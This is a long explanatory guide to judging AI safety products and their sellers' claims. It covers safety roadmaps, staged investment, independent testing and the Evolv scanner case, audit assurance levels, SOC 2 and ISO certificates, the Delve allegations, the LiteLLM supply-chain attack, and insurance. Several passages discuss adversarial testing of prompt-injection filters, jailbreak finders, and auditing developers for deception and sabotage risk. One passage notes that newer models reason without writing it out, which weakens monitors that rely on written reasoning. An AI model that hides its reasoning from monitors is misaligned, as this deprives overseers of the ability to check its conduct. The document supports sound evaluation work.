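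Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on future models. A buyer can allow for that by asking the company to commit to a result and leaving the method open. Some companies already make more precise commitments. Naver, for example, promised to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best policy on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

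The scoring involved judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the policy that came third. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, and what they do may be better or worse. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, even though it had committed in its policy to share evaluation results. A precisely worded roadmap therefore doesn't guarantee that the seller will deliver, but it lets the buyer recognise when the seller has failed to.

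### How safety research plans change

Even a prominent, well-funded plan can collapse within months. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years, but warned that the work might not succeed. OpenAI dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the effort. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months.

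The 20% looked like the easiest part of the plan to check, but Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to that amount. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. However, Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

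One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have provided very little for three years without breaking its promise.

The research goal was just as hard to check. OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved, but named no one who could decide this on the community's behalf. The announcement also set no interim goals. To spot the trouble early, an outside funder would have needed smaller results due every few months and a stated amount of computing power for each quarter.

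Some changes of plan are sensible. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand fully how AI models work inside. In December 2026 the team announced that it now concentrates on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This includes catching bad behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning. The team does not yet consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

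Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving safety problems directly. If a start-up's product still depends on fully explaining a model, an investor should ask why the start-up expects to succeed when two leading teams have changed course. The question matters less if the product needs only a partial explanation.

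A dated record of changes, with reasons, helps an investor tell a sensible change from a quietly weakened commitment. Anthropic's roadmap includes such a record. In May 2026, the company moved the deadline for a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for more urgent security work. In October, it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the project's main aims but had not focused on comparable physical security. An investor who reads "broadly" in a progress report should ask what is missing.

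In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first, but concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and publishes each version with a copy that marks the changes.

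An investor can ask a start-up for every version of its roadmap since the last funding round, marked up in the same way. UT Ventures also suggests asking what caused any change in the product's purpose over that period. It treats several changes to the main purpose as a warning that the technology could not solve the original problem.

### Paying in stages

Because plans change, an investor may not want to pay for the whole plan at the start. Suppose a start-up needs $10 million to develop a new way of detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models. The investor thinks there is a 30% chance that the method works. If it does, the investment returns $30 million, and otherwise it returns nothing. Investing the full $10 million at once would return $9 million on average (30% of $30 million), a loss of $1 million.

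The investor could instead spend $1 million on a test, and pay the other $9 million only if the method passes. No test is perfect, so suppose this one passes 80% of working methods and 10% of failing ones. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Profit or loss | Chance × profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works and passes | 24% | +$20 million | +$4.80 million |
| The method works but does not pass | 6% | −$1 million | −$0.06 million |
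| The method does not work but passes | 7% | −$10 million | −$0.70 million |
| The method does not work and does not pass | 63% | −$1 million | −$0.63 million |
| **Average result** | | | **+$3.41 million** |

Paying in stages turns an average loss of $1 million into an average gain of about $3.4 million, because the investor usually discovers a failing method after spending $1 million instead of $10 million. If the method passes the test, the chance that it works rises from 30% to 77%. The investor still loses money 76% of the time, so a board should expect most tests to end in a small loss.

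The gain depends on how well the test detects failing methods. If half of the failing methods passed, the average gain would fall to about $0.9 million. If all of them passed, as might happen with a rehearsed demo, a staged investment would lose $1 million on average, the same as investing at once.

With this test, staging does worse on average than investing at once if the investor thinks the method has more than about a 66% chance of working, partly because the test rejects a fifth of working methods. Testing also takes time, and the calculation leaves out any losses from the delay.

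The calculation also assumes that the investor can still buy in on the original terms after a successful test, when the company will probably be worth more. If a higher share price cut the investor's return from $30 million to $15 million, investing in stages would lose about $0.2 million on average. The investor should therefore agree on the price of the second stage before paying for the test.

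### Technical checks before investing

The most important check is whether an outsider can reproduce the start-up's main result. UT Ventures recommends a live demo with inputs nobody on the team has seen. This can expose a rehearsed performance, but it covers only a few cases. An independent engineer can provide stronger evidence by running the start-up's code on a model and data the start-up did not choose, and comparing the result with a target both sides wrote down beforehand. If the method works only when its inventor runs it, the company is far from having a product. UT Ventures warns that research teams with no experience deploying systems routinely fail to turn their work into products.

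The investor should also check whether the start-up has lasting access to the models it needs. A tool that reads a model's internal activity needs the numbers inside the model, which a company that keeps its model private can refuse to share. If the start-up has an agreement with such a company, the investor should read it to find out when it ends and who can cancel it. The risk is lower if the method also works on models that anyone can download. The plan should also state how much computing power the work needs and who has guaranteed it, since even a team inside OpenAI had trouble getting enough.

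A method that works on today's models may fail on the next ones. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that relies on written reasoning could therefore do poorly on this year's models even if it did well on last year's. To check for this, the investor can ask the start-up to finish developing its method on an older model and then run it, unchanged, on a newer one. If the method needs a lot of rework, the start-up will have to pay for that again with each new generation of models.

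A method that passes all these checks may still lose its market if model makers build the same feature into their own products. UT Ventures tells investors to ask what would remain defensible about the business if OpenAI or Google did this. Anthropic's automated jailbreak finder shows that companies selling red-teaming face this risk. But Anthropic reported its 24 results only for its own biological weapons filters, and a customer that uses models from several makers may prefer one independent tool for all of them. The investor can ask the start-up's customers whether they would keep paying if their model maker offered a similar feature for free.

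## Independent tests and audits: access, payment and control of the report

In the invented case, the seller has offered to run an adaptive test on the current version of its filter. The insurer would rather have someone else run it, so the seller suggests a testing firm that it calls independent. Verification is independent if the party doing it does not gain from the result and controls both the method and the report. A firm with no stake in the seller would not be independent if it let the seller rewrite its findings.

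The insurer can judge any verifier with five questions:

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the test? | The tester, who set the attacks and the pass mark before seeing any results | The seller wrote the criteria or left out a feature it advertises |
| Who paid? | The report names the payer, and the fee was the same whatever the result | The tester also receives sponsorship or consulting fees from the seller |
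| What access did the tester have? | Enough to check the claim in question, and the report describes it | The seller operated the product during the test |
| Who could edit or withhold the report? | The seller could point out factual errors, and the tester decided what to change | The seller could delete findings or stop publication |
| Which version did they test? | The version and settings in the contract | An older version, or settings that customers don't get |

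A bad answer shows the buyer what to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong. The history of a weapons scanner shows how much a report can leave out when most of the answers are bad.

### The Evolv weapons scanner

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner that uses AI to tell weapons from harmless objects such as keys. Its customers include stadiums, hospitals and more than 800 US schools. In 2021 its chief executive said the company had electronic signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

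That year the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner. NCS4 scored it 2.84 out of 3 in a public report released in March 2022. Evolv advertised the result as validation from a "fully independent third party".

NCS4 had also produced a private version. IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, obtained it through a freedom of information request and shared it with the BBC. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, the private version gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives. The scanner missed them 42% of the time in 24 walkthroughs. With so few walkthroughs, the true miss rate could have been anywhere from about 24% to 61%.

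Averaging hid this weakness in the public report. IPVM found that the report combined eight assessments of weapon detection into one score of 2.7. If knife detection scored 1.3, the other seven assessments must have averaged about 2.9. The overall score also gave knife detection no more weight than a tablet icon that warns of a lost connection.

Evolv had a large part in choosing the test. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that NCS4 sent the company a template for the scoring criteria. Evolv filled it in over several drafts and delivered the last one the day before the test. The criterion for knives set no minimum detection rate. NCS4 also did not test laptops, although false alarms on them were a known problem for schools.

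The report then went through at least 14 drafts. In one, an Evolv employee marked deletions in tracked changes, including the 1.3 score and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". The test's scorers had recommended "full transparency to potential customers", but the public version also left out that comment.

Evolv was also paying NCS4. A draft agreement named the company as "sponsor" at a fixed price. The amount is not in the documents, but two people familiar with the costs told IPVM it was about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, at a listed price of $10,000 each. The public report did not mention the payment or the luncheon sponsorships.

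NCS4 replied that it had not let Evolv edit the report directly and had used tracked changes only to collect feedback. It said the evaluators approved any changes to their comments, and that it had not altered the ratings Evolv called low. It also said its reports record observations and are not "a validation of capabilities", which contradicts how Evolv had advertised this one.

Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores. IPVM found an email, sent the day before publication, in which the company's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a low score for the scanner's audible alert. NCS4 kept the score. Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions, but argued that publishing them would give attackers a "blueprint". It offered the private report to current and prospective customers who signed a confidentiality agreement.

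IPVM is a hostile critic of both organisations, and Evolv had refused to let it test the scanner. But IPVM's main evidence is the organisations' own documents, and neither organisation disputed the private scores in its reply. The test had found the problem with knives, but a buyer who read only the public report would not have known about it. A buyer should therefore get the full report directly from the tester.

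It is also worth confirming with a named verifier that the test took place. Evolv falsely claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology, according to BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story*.

### The FTC's action and what followed

In October 2022 a student was stabbed at a school with a seven-inch knife that Evolv's scanner had reportedly failed to detect. School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, which led to a 50% false alarm rate, according to the FTC.

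The FTC took action against Evolv in November 2024. Ferguson (2024) summarises the complaint's two counts in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. One alleged that Evolv had made false and unsupported claims about how well the scanner worked. The other, about the NCS4 report, alleged that Evolv had called NCS4 fully independent without disclosing that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information and sponsored the luncheons.

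Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and paid no money. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars the company from making claims about its products, including about "testing, or the results of any testing", without competent and reliable evidence. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, probably because they had had a chance to see how the scanner performed.

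Evolv (2024) said that the order affected about 4% of its installed scanners and that the FTC had not challenged the product's core efficacy. But the complaint alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. A court approved the order in December 2024. *Evolv retains 92% of education clients post-FTC resolution* (2025) reports that, by Evolv's count, 92% of its school customers kept their contracts. Those customers may have valued the scanner for finding guns, or may not have wanted to replace it, so the figure is weak evidence of how many knives it misses.

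Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that shareholders had accused Evolv of misleading them about its main product, testing, contracts and accounting. A court gave that settlement preliminary approval in April 2026. In August, Evolv reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was still investigating its marketing. A separate shareholder settlement, which also had only preliminary approval at that point, would require the board to discuss compliance with the FTC order at least once a year, according to Evolv's *Form 8-K* (2026).

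The business kept growing throughout, with revenue in the second quarter of 2026 up 34% from a year earlier, so an investor who checked only sales would have missed the weakness in the evidence.

### What each level of access can reveal

A tester can find only the problems that its access allows it to see. For the insurer's filter, the levels would look like this:

| Access | What the tester can do | What this can reveal | What may stay hidden |
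|---|---|---|---|
| Outside use only ("black box") | Send messages and see whether the filter passes, blocks or flags them | Missed attacks and false alarms | Why the filter failed, and whether it saw the test messages in training |
| Partial internal access ("grey box") | Also see scores, change settings, read some test records and interview staff | Attacks that nearly got through, and bad results missing from the brochure | Problems in records that the seller did not share |
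| Full access ("white box") | Also inspect the code, the AI model's internal numbers and the training data | Leaked test messages, or code that treats a tester's messages differently | Records that the seller has hidden or altered, and unknown kinds of weakness |

How much access is worth paying for depends on the claim being tested. A tester can measure a detection rate without internal access, provided it can send many messages and adapt its attacks. But checking a seller's claim that it never trained the filter on a public benchmark requires someone to look at the training data.

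If the filter runs on the seller's computers, the seller can also read every test message and could use them to improve the filter's score on the next test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the tester's consent. Testers can also put distinctive marker text in their messages, which may later show whether someone trained a model on them.

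### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Each level describes how much the auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Cost | Can detect | Takes on trust |
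|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly outside use, with some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring failures of safeguards | Most of what the company says |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial internal access and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | That the parts examined are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
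| 3: high | Several years; full access | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: very high | Continuous; full access, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks |

When the paper appeared in January 2026, level 1 was the highest level reached in practice. Examples of level 1 include a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, carried out by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The paper predicted that level 2 would become practical during 2026 but described levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Buyers should be sceptical if a seller claims that an auditor has ruled out deception.

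The scheme does not apply directly to a company like the filter's seller. The paper leaves out businesses that only build on other companies' models, and notes that an audit of one would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. Some of the checks at higher levels, such as searching for secret training runs, have little relevance to a filter. A level 1 audit would also cost between half and all of the insurer's annual licence fee.

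The insurer can still adopt the practice of listing what the tester took on trust. It can also use the paper's warning that an audit may be right about the part it examined and wrong about the whole. For example, a tester might examine the seller's best version while customers get a cheaper one. Or the filter and the assistant might each pass a separate test, even though the assistant can act on a document before the filter has finished scanning it. The insurer should have the tester attack the filter and the assistant together, set up as customers will use them.

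In the invented case, suppose a testing firm quotes $60,000 for a three-week adaptive test in which it would see the filter's scores and settings but not its code. This is closest to the paper's level 1, because the firm would still rely on the seller's word for much of what happens inside the product.

### Why sellers usually pay, and how to make that tolerable

Sellers often pay for tests because one report can help them win many customers, and no single customer wants to pay for evidence that its competitors can use for free. The tester also needs the seller's cooperation to get access. For example, Anthropic commissioned the 720-attempt test of its own coding agent.

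A tester who wants more work may avoid upsetting the client. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. A fixed fee is necessary but does not solve this problem. NCS4 had a fixed-price agreement with Evolv, yet Evolv still helped write the criteria and shape the report.

The insurer can accept a test that the seller pays for if:

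- the insurer picks the testing firm;
- the firm earns only a small share of its income from the seller, and sells it nothing else;
- the people leading the test own no shares in the seller and have not recently worked there;
- the firm sets the method and pass marks in writing before it starts;
- the report discloses who paid and any other ties; and
- the firm sends the full report to the insurer and the seller at the same time.

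Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. The seller's $60,000 would be 3% of the income of a testing firm that earns $2 million a year, well below either threshold, but 30% for a firm that earns $200,000.

The seller should still be able to correct mistakes, since testers can misread a setting or use the product wrongly. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting companies comment on a draft at set points and recording their objections. The tester can then publish a disputed finding with the seller's response beside it. If the seller wants a shorter public version, the tester should confirm in writing that it is a fair summary, which would have been hard to do for one that left out the score for knives.

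### The case against outside checks

**Cost** is a reasonable objection to testing small purchases. A $60,000 test makes no sense for a $20,000 product that guards a chatbot answering questions about office hours. The test is easier to justify for the insurer, which would spend a tenth of one year's fee to learn whether the product provides any protection against fraudulent claims.

An audit that takes six months may describe a version the seller has already replaced. A narrow test of the riskiest claims can finish in weeks, while the lawyers are still working on the contract.

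A seller may also fear that a tester will leak its trade secrets to competitors or its weaknesses to attackers. Evolv's argument about giving attackers a blueprint had some merit, and the BBC itself chose not to say which knives the scanner missed. But companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict agreements. Testers can work on the seller's premises or on computers that the seller monitors, as long as it cannot watch or influence the tests. They don't need any of the seller's code to measure the detection rate.

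**The shortage of qualified testers** is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers and combining specialists from several firms, but neither will produce many experienced auditors quickly. Some of them also work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, and would benefit from more demand for that work. Testing one filter takes fewer skills than auditing a leading AI developer, so a university laboratory or a firm that already tests computer security may be able to do it if its staff have attacked AI systems before.

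Outside checks can also create false confidence, because people tend to think an audit guarantees more than it does. Even so, government institutes in the US and UK have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The insurer has good reason to pay for a test of the claims that affect payments and customers' private details, but can do without one for the other claims.

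### When a finding lapses

An update can make a test result out of date, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. This would stop a seller from advertising an old score for an updated product.

There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit, so the buyer, seller and tester have to decide beforehand. The insurer might use these rules:

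| Change | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|
| The seller replaces the AI model inside the filter | The detection and false alarm rates lapse until someone repeats the test |
| The seller changes the threshold | Both rates lapse, but the tester can recalculate them from the scores it saved |
| The insurer starts accepting photographs of invoices | The finding still covers typed documents, and photographs need their own test |
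| The insurer lets the assistant approve larger payments | The rates still hold, but the insurer decides again whether they are good enough |
| Nothing changes for a year | The finding lapses, because attackers have had a year to find new methods |

These rules would make a seller that updates its filter every week pay for constant testing. To reduce that expense, the tester can keep a private set of messages and run it automatically after each small update, which costs little once the set exists. A fall in the score would trigger a fuller test. Because the score would not measure how the filter handles new attacks, the insurer would still need an adaptive test after a major change and at least once a year, even if the score held steady.

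### When no independent test exists

Many products will not have been independently tested. The most direct solution is for the buyer to commission a test, choose the tester and own the report. The buyer needs the seller's written permission first, because a product's terms of use may forbid attacks on it, even as part of a test.

Buyers can also share the cost. If the insurer found five other companies considering the same filter, the $60,000 test would cost each of the six $10,000. They would have to agree on the version, the settings and the main kinds of attack. Each could then pay for a few hundred extra messages suited to its own business, since a bank, for example, wouldn't need to test the filter on doctored repair invoices. The seller may be willing to introduce the companies to each other, because one shared test is less work for its engineers than six separate ones.

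If neither option is practical, the buyer should commit less. The insurer could use the filter only to flag messages, leave payment approval to a person, and avoid a long contract. An investor could pay in stages, with an outside test before the second payment.

A seller may have a good reason to refuse a particular tester, such as the tester's work for a competitor. It should then be able to suggest another tester or a safer way to give access. If it rejects every outside test without a convincing reason, the insurer should assume the results would have been disappointing.

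## Certificates, standards and insurance: what each one vouches for

Sellers that have no independent test of their product often have certificates. These may be genuine, but most don't cover how well the product works. Some cover how the company manages its work, such as whether it has a process for assessing the risks of its AI. Others cover its security controls, such as who can log in to its servers. Only a few involve testing what the product does, so a company can hold several certificates and still sell a product that works poorly.

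In the invented case, the filter's seller has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an insurance policy that covers failures of the filter. The certificate and the report could both be valid even if the filter caught 40% of malicious messages instead of 90%.

### What the main badges cover

| Badge | Who issues it | What they examine | Period covered | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
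| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification company | How an organisation manages its AI work, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | Three years, with yearly check-ups | Whether any particular product works |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | A licensed accounting firm | Whether the design of the security controls is suitable | A single date | Whether staff follow the controls |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | A licensed accounting firm | Whether the controls also worked in practice | A past period, usually 3 to 12 months | Detection and false alarm rates |
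| AIUC-1 | The start-up AIUC, using approved auditors | An AI agent's safeguards, including how it responds to attacks | One year, with repeat tests each quarter | New kinds of attack, and the customer's own set-up |
| AILuminate grade | The industry group MLCommons | A chat model's replies to hazardous prompts | The version tested | Instructions hidden in documents, and the customer's own use |

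**ISO/IEC 42001** dates from December 2023. Certification companies issue the certificates, not ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that wrote the standard. A national accreditation body, such as ANAB in the US, checks the certifiers. The standard requires a company to set its own objectives for its AI and review its progress, so a seller that aimed to catch 70% of attacks could qualify as easily as one that aimed for 99%.

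A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for certifiers, including the skills their auditors need. It appeared in July 2025, after some certifiers had already started work. The accounting firm Sensiba reports that ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024. A buyer shown an early certificate should ask whether anyone has since assessed the certifier against the newer rules.

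**SOC 2** reports follow rules from the AICPA, the US professional body for accountants. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, the current criteria date from 2017, with guidance revised in 2022, so they were not written with AI agents in mind. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments on a proposed update until 15 January 2027.

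Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* notes that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were not designed to validate an AI system's accuracy. The firm sells an alternative, an agreed-upon procedures report, in which an accountant runs specific checks the client has agreed to and reports the findings. The insurer could use one for a narrow task, such as re-tallying the test results behind the seller's 90%, but would still need someone else to judge whether the test was a good one.

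**AIUC-1** comes closest to a product test. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it is positioned as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". It covers prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, which existing certifications leave out. The accounting firm KPMG put its own agent through the scheme's adversarial testing, and lists Harvey and the coding tool Cursor among the other holders. Each certificate covers one agent, so a company that sells filters might hold one for its customer-support agent but not for its filter.

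Zeltser thinks the certificate's value will depend on the scheme's structure, governance and market acceptance. The structure is unusual because AIUC offers certification, auditing and insurance together, according to an announcement by Fieldguide (2026), a certified company. If AIUC bears some of the losses on the agents it insures, it has a reason to be strict. But it also earns more by certifying more agents, so a buyer should find out who pays the claims.

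AIUC and the AICPA are developing a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, expects a full launch in early 2027. Until then, a seller that advertises the certification can at most have taken part in the pilot.

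**AILuminate** grades chat models from "poor" to "excellent" on their replies to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Most of the grades are relative to a set of reference models. "Good" means that a model gives roughly as many unsafe replies as those models do, rather than meeting a fixed level of safety. A grade for the model inside the insurer's assistant would be useful background, but it would not show whether the filter catches a doctored invoice.

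The UK government has concentrated on the assessors. Its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, as steps towards certifying them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new ways of testing AI. The roadmap is a plan for improving the assurance market, so a seller cannot cite it as approval of a product.

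### The allegations against Delve

A certificate's value also depends on whether the auditor did the work. Delve is a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous author, writing as an employee of one of its customers, accused it of faking much of the process (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The author alleges that Delve supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. Audit firms then allegedly approved the reports without real testing.

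Leaked documents provide some support. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the auditor's conclusions were the same word for word, including a sentence with a missing word. Some repetition is innocent, because accountants use standard wording for their opinions. Identical tests and risk assessments would be much harder to explain, since companies have different systems and weaknesses.

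Delve denied the allegations. It said it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, independent licensed auditors write the final opinions, and customers can choose their own auditor. It described the ready-made evidence as standard templates. Four days after its first reply, it offered customers free repeat audits, which is not an admission that the original audits were bad.

The public case therefore consists of an accusation, leaked documents and a denial. None of these is a finding by a court or regulator, and a buyer should not assume that every certificate obtained through Delve is worthless. But a buyer can reasonably ask a seller for a new audit, which costs far less than a security breach.

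DeepDelver's account also includes a warning sign that a buyer could spot without technical knowledge. Delve allegedly cut its price for a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $6,000 and added an ISO certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the test, it would cover only $30 an hour.

Oliver, an accountant, points out in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that it is unclear who checks SOC 2 reports when the companies involved are private. Oliver had not verified the allegations but considered them specific enough to take seriously. The AICPA's main check is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work, but a review is required only once every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025).

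A reviewer who opened only one report would not notice that hundreds of others were the same. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that the AICPA has since told reviewers who see signs of elevated risk to compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards. This should make mass-produced audits easier to detect, although a firm may still issue many reports between reviews.

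### What happened at LiteLLM

LiteLLM makes widely used software that connects developers to more than 100 AI models. The company said on its website that it was certified to SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, an information security standard. Delve had handled the certification work, according to a TechCrunch report cited by TechInformed.

On 24 March 2026, days after the accusations against Delve, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM's software containing malware designed to steal passwords and cloud account keys. The infected versions were available for about 40 minutes. A week later, developers were downloading the software about 3.5 million times a day, a rate of roughly 97,000 downloads every 40 minutes. Many downloads during the attack would have been of older, safe versions, so the number of victims was probably much lower.

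LiteLLM traced the attack to Trivy, another company's security scanner, which attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release process without locking it to a specific version, and it kept long-lived release passwords in the same environment.

Nothing here shows that a poor audit caused the attack. A careful auditor might have missed the weakness too, although SOC 2 covers how a company manages its suppliers. The timing made the two stories look more closely connected than the evidence supports.

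The attack shows why a buyer should care about a seller's security controls. The insurer's filter would read every customer message, so a compromised update could expose medical details and bank accounts. A sound SOC 2 report is useful evidence about that risk, but it doesn't cover the filter's detection rate.

LiteLLM paused its releases, hired outside investigators and said it would seek new certificates with help from independent auditors and Vanta, another compliance company. It has since announced, in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, that customers can request the new report. They should check who signed it and whether it covers March.

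### How to check a certificate

The buyer should first ask for the document that supports each compliance claim. For SOC 2, this is the full report, which sellers usually share under a confidentiality agreement. For an ISO standard, it is the certificate with its statement of scope. The details of the seller's documents below are invented.

**Scope.** The seller's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers software development at its head office. It does not cover the new document scanner, which comes from a small company in another city that the seller bought this year. The SOC 2 report leaves out the cloud company that hosts the filter, so the insurer asks for that company's own report. The SOC 2 report also lists duties that fall to customers, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave, and the controls may fail if the insurer does not carry them out.

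**Exceptions.** An "unqualified" opinion means the auditor had no serious reservations, but the report may still list exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work. The seller's auditor checked 25 software updates and found no record of approval for 3 of them. That is 12% of the sample, but with so few records the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. The insurer asks what went wrong with the three updates and whether the seller has fixed the cause.

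**The auditor.** For an ISO certificate, the buyer checks the accreditation body's website to confirm that the certifier is accredited for that standard, since a certifier accredited for ISO 27001 may not be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. For SOC 2, SOC2Auditors recommends confirming that the accounting firm has an active state licence, has recently passed peer review and is not suspended. IANS also suggests asking whether the auditor designed its own tests, whether it has a business relationship with the seller's compliance platform, and how many clients it audits each year. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, includes AIUC-1 certification in its public registry, so buyers can check a certificate without relying on the seller.

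The seller's SOC 2 report covers January to June 2026, but the seller released the current version of the filter in September. The report still provides some evidence about that version, because the same staff probably approve updates in the same way. The seller can also provide a letter stating that nothing important has changed since June, though this is only the seller's word. Tests of an earlier version of the filter are much weaker evidence about the current one. If the seller had an AIUC-1 certificate, the insurer would need to check that it covers the version on offer and which edition of the standard it used, because AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

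The insurer then adds a row to its claim register, recording "SOC 2 certified" as "security controls worked, with one exception, from January to June 2026". The rows for the 90% and the 1% don't change.

### What insurance can tell a buyer

An insurance policy has one advantage over a certificate, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the product. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that "the premium becomes the audit", because putting a price on jailbreaks and data leaks disciplines companies faster than any written framework. AIUC has raised $40 million for a standard backed by insurance. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, suggests that chief executives ask who will underwrite a system and what the policy excludes.

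The terms of a seller's insurance need careful reading. Suppose the filter's seller has a policy that pays up to $5 million a year if the filter "fails to perform as described". The seller claims a detection rate of 90%, so the filter can miss one malicious message in ten and still perform as described. If a fraudulent repair bill got through to the buyer, which is itself an insurer, that would probably not count as a failure. The policy would be more useful if it paid whenever the detection rate fell below 80% in an agreed test.

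All of the seller's customers share the $5 million limit, and the brochure lists 40 of them. If a new attack got past the filter everywhere in the same week, the 40 firms and the insurer would each get about $122,000.

This kind of shared failure is one reason underwriters are cautious about AI. House fires in different towns are mostly unrelated, but one faulty model can harm thousands of customers at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Such a broad exclusion is weak evidence against any one product, because the underwriter may never have looked at that product. But it can leave a buyer without cover, so the insurer buying the filter should check its own policies before relying on them to pay for the filter's mistakes.

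A narrow exclusion is more informative. If the seller's policy covered typed messages but not uploaded documents, the underwriter might have tested the scanner and found it weak, or might have had no data on it. Either would be a reason for the insurer to test the scanner first.

The price is harder to interpret. If the underwriter charges $50,000 a year for the policy and expects to pay out 60% of that, or $30,000, the price would fit a 0.6% chance each year of a claim for the full $5 million. If a competitor charges $25,000 to win business in a new market, the same calculation gives 0.3%, even though the filter has not changed. The price also depends on what the policy excludes and how much the underwriter knows. With few past claims to learn from, the underwriter's estimate may be little better than a guess.

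The insurer can ask whether the underwriter tested the filter or relied on a questionnaire filled in by the seller, and whether it has ever paid a claim on a similar product. It can also ask whether the company that assessed the risk agreed to pay the claims itself or earns a commission while someone else pays. Finally, the insurer can ask the company that covers its own liability whether installing the filter would reduce the premium. That company gains nothing from the sale, so a discount would be a better sign than the seller's policy.

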